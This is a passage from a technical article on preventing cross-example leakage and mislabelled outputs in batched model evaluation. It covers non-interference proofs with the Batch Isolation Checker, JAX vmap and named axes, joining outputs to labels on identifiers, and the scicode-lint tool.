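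*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) did this on a larger scale with a tool for auditing evaluations. The tool detected planted faults of five kinds in all 675 scenarios and raised no false alarms on 330 legitimate variations, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.15%. It correctly located 98.19% of the faults, just short of the 99% target set in advance. The study also included a sham injection, which went through the steps of planting a fault without changing anything. The results were bit-for-bit identical, so the planting procedure itself didn't trigger the alarms.

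Planted bugs, like those torchtest2's developer added to hundreds of models, represent only the mistakes somebody thought of. The ranking study's tool itself had a bug in the code that reads models' answers, which was found when two sets of records didn't match. The study had kept the raw predictions, so the audit could be repeated without rerunning the models.

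## Can separation be guaranteed without running tests?

A test shows only what the code does with the inputs the programmer tried. If a model has 50,000 tokens, a five-token review has about $3 \cdot 10^{23}$ possible replacements, and a substitution test uses only a few of them. To guarantee that examples stay separate whatever they contain, the programmer has to analyse the code or write it so that mixing is impossible.

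### Non-interference

The property to prove is non-interference. According to *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Goguen and Meseguer introduced it to describe when a system with several users protects one user's sensitive input from the others. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) defines it for a deterministic program whose data is divided into a more sensitive and a less sensitive part. Changing the more sensitive part must never change the less sensitive part of the result.

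In a batch, the other examples take the place of the sensitive data. Example $i$ is safe from interference if, for any two batches of the same size,

$$x_i = x'_i \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1, \dots, x_n)_i = F(x'_1, \dots, x'_n)_i.$$

A substitution test checks this condition for one pair of batches, while a proof has to cover every pair.

Non-interference doesn't guarantee correct output. A program that returns 0 for every review satisfies it. So does a program that adds the batch size to every score, even though each review's score then depends on how many others are in the batch.

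If a model chooses its words at random, its answer can change between runs even when nothing leaks. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires that documents a user isn't allowed to read must not change the probability of any answer the user could get. The same condition for a batch is that the other examples must not change the probability of any output for a given example.

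### Following labels through a model

Küchler and colleagues wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that can prove non-interference for some models. It reads models in ONNX, a file format that describes a model as a graph of operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. The checker sends labels through this graph in place of numbers. Each label records which examples could have affected the value at that point.

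The checker first labels every value in example 1 with a 1, every value in example 2 with a 2, and so on. The model's weights get a neutral label because they don't depend on any example. The checker then tracks the labels through each operation and compares those that reach the output with the expected ones.

A value can depend on any combination of examples, and a batch of 64 has $2^{64}$ possible combinations. To avoid storing them, the checker keeps only the smallest and largest label that have reached each value. An input value from example 1 has the pair (1, 1). When an operation combines two values, their pairs combine as

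$$(a, b) \star (c, d) = (\min(a, c),\ \max(b, d)).$$

The neutral pair is $(+\infty, -\infty)$, which leaves any other pair unchanged. The table follows two examples through a short calculation.

| Operation | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Add a constant weight | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Replace negative values with zero | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Subtract the maximum over the batch | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

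The maximum over the batch combines (1, 1) and (2, 2) into (1, 2). Subtracting this maximum gives both examples the pair (1, 2), so the checker flags the model.

Tracking only the smallest and largest labels is enough, because a value depends on a single example exactly when the two are equal. A value labeled (1, 3) may or may not depend on example 2, but either way it depends on more than one example. Later operations can't make the two labels equal, because they never raise the smallest or lower the largest.

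The final comparison also catches outputs in the wrong order. If the model swaps two rows, the first output has the pair (2, 2), which contains a single label, but not the expected one.

Operations that move values move their labels in the same way. When code reshapes two examples of three steps each into three rows of two, as in the earlier recurrent network case, the left column gets the labels 1, 1 and 2. The network combines the values in that column, so the output for example 1 gets the pair (1, 2). Transposing the array instead gives the left column the labels 1, 1 and 1.

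Some operations use one input to select from another. If the index is a constant 0, the result needs only the first row's label, but a random index could select any row, so the result needs every row's label. The checker therefore marks random values separately from constants.

Because the labels don't depend on the values in a particular batch, the checker can catch leaks that tests miss, such as the bug that adds $\max(0, u)$ from a neighbour, which a gradient check can overlook. Ignoring the values can also cause false alarms. A model that adds the batch mean to each score and then subtracts it again keeps its examples separate, but the checker would flag it. It would probably also flag several examples packed into one row, even with a correct attention mask, because the rule for matrix multiplication combines labels even where the weights are zero.

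### A scan of 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They selected the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model in the 519 repositories with suitable licences, which gave 1,680 files.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leakage | 361 | 21% |
| Leakage found | 269 | 16% |
| No result | 1,050 | 63% |

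The checker produced no result for the files in the last row, so they might be safe or unsafe. Each failed to meet at least one of four requirements. A file had to pass ONNX's own validity check, and every array in the model had to have a size that the software could work out in advance. The researchers also had to establish whether the model used batches and which axis held the examples. Finally, the checker needed a label rule for every operation in the model.

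All the leakage came from an operation called `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, which uses one quantisation scale for the whole batch. The scan therefore found no published model that applied softmax to the wrong axis or mixed examples by reshaping an array. The checker flagged 43% of the 630 files for which it reached a verdict, but this percentage isn't an estimate for models in general, because the researchers deliberately selected files with reduced precision.

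The checker is practical for a single model. Checking even the most complex models in the scan took less than 30 minutes on an ordinary server without a GPU, and a model needs only one check for each set of input sizes.

### What the proof leaves out

Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a proof for batches of two examples with 16 tokens each doesn't cover batches of eight with 512 tokens each. Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every version that goes into use. An evaluation that pads each batch to its longest example may use hundreds of different lengths, so it would need either hundreds of checks or one fixed length for all batches.

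The checker also can't handle models where an array's size depends on the data. For example, an operation that returns the positions of all non-zero values gives a longer list for some inputs than for others.

A proof applies to the ONNX graph, which is often a converted copy of the model. If a researcher runs the original in PyTorch with hooks attached, the proof doesn't cover the hooks, and it covers the rest only if the conversion was accurate. A programmer also has to tell the checker which axis holds the examples, and if they specify the wrong one, the proof applies to that axis instead.

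Code with some padding errors can also satisfy non-interference. If the code reads the wrong token from a left-padded row, the output still carries only that example's label. Küchler and colleagues also treat the shapes of the inputs as public information, so the proof doesn't rule out a neighbour's length affecting an output through padding.

The proof also doesn't cover the code that loads examples, saves outputs and matches them to labels. Extending the method to that code would be difficult. A proof is feasible for a model graph because the graph has few branches and loops, but in ordinary programs this kind of analysis can usually find only possible leaks. For the rest of an evaluation, it is more practical to write the code so that common mistakes either can't occur or stop the program.

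### Writing the function for one example

One way to keep examples separate is to write a function for a single example and let a library extend it to a batch. JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, does this with `vmap`. JAX's *Automatic vectorization* demonstrates `vmap` with a function that slides three weights along a list of numbers and sums the products at each position. For the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the weights 2, 3, 4, the function returns 11, 20 and 29.

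In simplified form, the single-example function and a version rewritten by hand for batches are:

```
def convolve(x, w):
    return stack([dot(x[i-1:i+2], w)
                  for i in range(1, len(x) - 1)])

def convolve_batch(xs, ws):
    return stack([sum(xs[:, i-1:i+2] * ws, axis=1)
                  for i in range(1, xs.shape[-1] - 1)], axis=1)
```

The rewritten version has to name the correct axis in several places. Without the last `axis=1`, it returns one row per position instead of one row per example. With two examples, the result is 3×2 instead of 2×3, so the mistake is visible. With three examples, both results are 3×3, so the shape doesn't reveal that the first row contains the first output of every example. The guide calls rewriting complex functions by hand "messy and error-prone".

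In JAX, `jax.vmap(convolve)` takes a function written for a single example and adds the batch axis. Because the function receives only one example, an ordinary softmax, mean or reshape inside it can't use values from the others. Row $i$ of the result is therefore the output for example $i$ alone, apart from rounding.

A programmer can still combine examples on purpose by naming the batch axis and summing over it. JAX's reference documentation does this with three rows containing the numbers 0 to 11. Each row of the result is 12, 15, 18, 21, the sum of the three input rows. Batch normalisation in training mode needs this kind of operation. Because the programmer has to refer to the axis by name, a reviewer can search the code for every place where examples may mix.

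`vmap` also depends on the programmer to identify the batch axis. It uses the first axis by default, and the `in_axes` option selects another. If a 5-by-5 array stores one example per column, forgetting this option makes JAX treat each row as an example. The result has a plausible shape, but each row mixes all five examples.

`vmap` pairs two lists, such as inputs and weights, by position. It would pair outputs and labels the same way, so shuffling only one of them beforehand produces the wrong pairs. The examples in an array still need equal lengths, so `vmap` doesn't remove the need for padding or prevent the code from reading the wrong token.

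### Checking shapes and naming axes

Another precaution is to assert each array's expected shape in the code, so that the program stops on a mismatch. For instance, a scoring function might require two arrays of shape (batch,), which rules out the broadcasting error. But a shape check compares only sizes, so it misses cases where the code reshaped an array instead of transposing it, or put two axes of equal size in the wrong order.

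Named axes avoid this confusion by storing a name with each axis. Haliax, a library that adds named axes to JAX, has its own version of `vmap` that takes an axis's name instead of its number. A programmer can map over the axis named "batch" wherever it is in the array, and the library puts the axis back in the output. Similarly, a programmer can apply softmax over the classes by naming the "class" axis. Swapping two axes of equal size then doesn't change which values the operation uses, because each name moves with its axis.

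Axis names are only as reliable as the step that assigns them. If a file stores activations in the order (position, example) and the loading code labels the axes "batch" and "position", every later step will use the wrong axis. Names also don't record the order of entries along an axis. If the outputs are shuffled and the labels are not, the code will pair them wrongly even though both have a "batch" axis of the same length.

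### Joining outputs and labels on an identifier

Looking up each label by a permanent identifier prevents that error. If `data` contains the original records and `saved` contains the outputs, the scoring code can be as short as this:

```
label = {r.id: r.label for r in data}
assert len(label) == len(data)
ids = [r.id for r in saved]
assert len(ids) == len(set(ids))
assert set(ids) == set(label)
score = mean([match(r.output, label[r.id]) for r in saved])
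```

The first check stops the program if two examples share an identifier. The other two stop it if an output is repeated, missing or unknown. If the three film reviews have the identifiers a, b and c and their outputs arrive in the order c, a, b, the accuracy is still two thirds. Sorting by length, parallel requests and independent shuffling no longer affect the accuracy, as long as each record keeps its identifier.

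The checks are necessary because a join can hide missing and repeated records. By default, many table-processing tools keep only identifiers that appear in both tables. If ten of 500 outputs are missing, the join returns 490 rows without an error, and the average leaves out the ten failures. Repeated identifiers can add rows instead. If an identifier appears twice in each table, the join normally returns four rows, one for each combination.

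Identifiers don't usually pass through the model, which takes in tokens and returns logits. The code sets the identifiers aside, runs the batch and then attaches them to the outputs by position. If a bug shifts the outputs by one before the identifiers are attached, each output gets a valid identifier that belongs to another example, and all three checks pass. The stub that returns identifiers from its input can test this process. Errors are less likely if the process stays inside one short function, with no sorting or filtering between setting the identifiers aside and attaching them.

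Identifiers don't affect what happens inside the model either. If the code subtracts the batch mean from every score, each score depends on the other examples in the batch, but a join on identifiers still matches it to the correct label.

### Automated code review

Existing code may use none of these designs, and rewriting it can take a long time. A linter can help a programmer decide where to look by reading the source code, without running it, and flagging likely mistakes. Most linters apply fixed rules, but *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a language model to look for mistakes that make scientific Python code give wrong results without crashing.

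The tool has 66 patterns, each written as a question about one mistake. One question is whether the code rescales the training data using a mean or maximum calculated from data that includes the test set. A large language model wrote the questions in advance, and a small one answers all 66 for each file in one to two and a half minutes. The patterns cover training (19), running trained models (12), numerical errors (10), speed (11) and reproducibility (14).

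The tool was right 97.7% of the time on short test files written for each pattern, but it did much worse on real code. In the table, precision is the share of the tool's warnings that were correct.

| Code | Judge | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks from Kaggle, a data science site (one kind of test-data leakage) | people | 65% |
| Published research used to improve the questions | language model | 62% |
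| Published research kept separate | language model | 54% |

In the notebooks, the tool found every case of that kind of leakage. For the research code, Samsonau didn't measure how many mistakes the tool missed, and another language model judged whether its warnings were correct. Warnings rated critical most need a person to check them, because only 5 of 21 were correct (24%) in the research code used to improve the questions, compared with 68% of those rated high and 72% of those rated medium. In the separate set, the training patterns had a precision of 11%.

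The paper doesn't list all 66 patterns, and none of those it names detects outputs paired with the wrong labels or operations on the wrong batch axis. It mentions checks for errors in PyTorch's inference mode, which may include forgetting to switch batch normalisation to its fixed statistics. Another pattern flags exact comparisons between floating-point numbers, so the tool might flag a substitution test that correctly requires identical bits.

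A programmer could add a question about pairing, such as whether the code filters one list and then joins it to another by position. But the tool examines one file at a time, and many pairing errors involve two files, as when one script saves activations and another loads the labels. The tool also works best on files that contain a complete analysis, and only 119 of the 884 files that Samsonau considered in the first set of research code did.

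Samsonau considers conventional linters more reliable for mistakes that a fixed rule can describe, such as joining lists of different lengths with Python's `zip`. Since Python 3.10, `zip` has accepted `strict=True`, which raises an error when the lengths differ, so a linter rule could flag every call without it. This setting would have exposed the mismatched lists in Zhang and colleagues' project, but it can't detect when two lists of equal length are in different orders.
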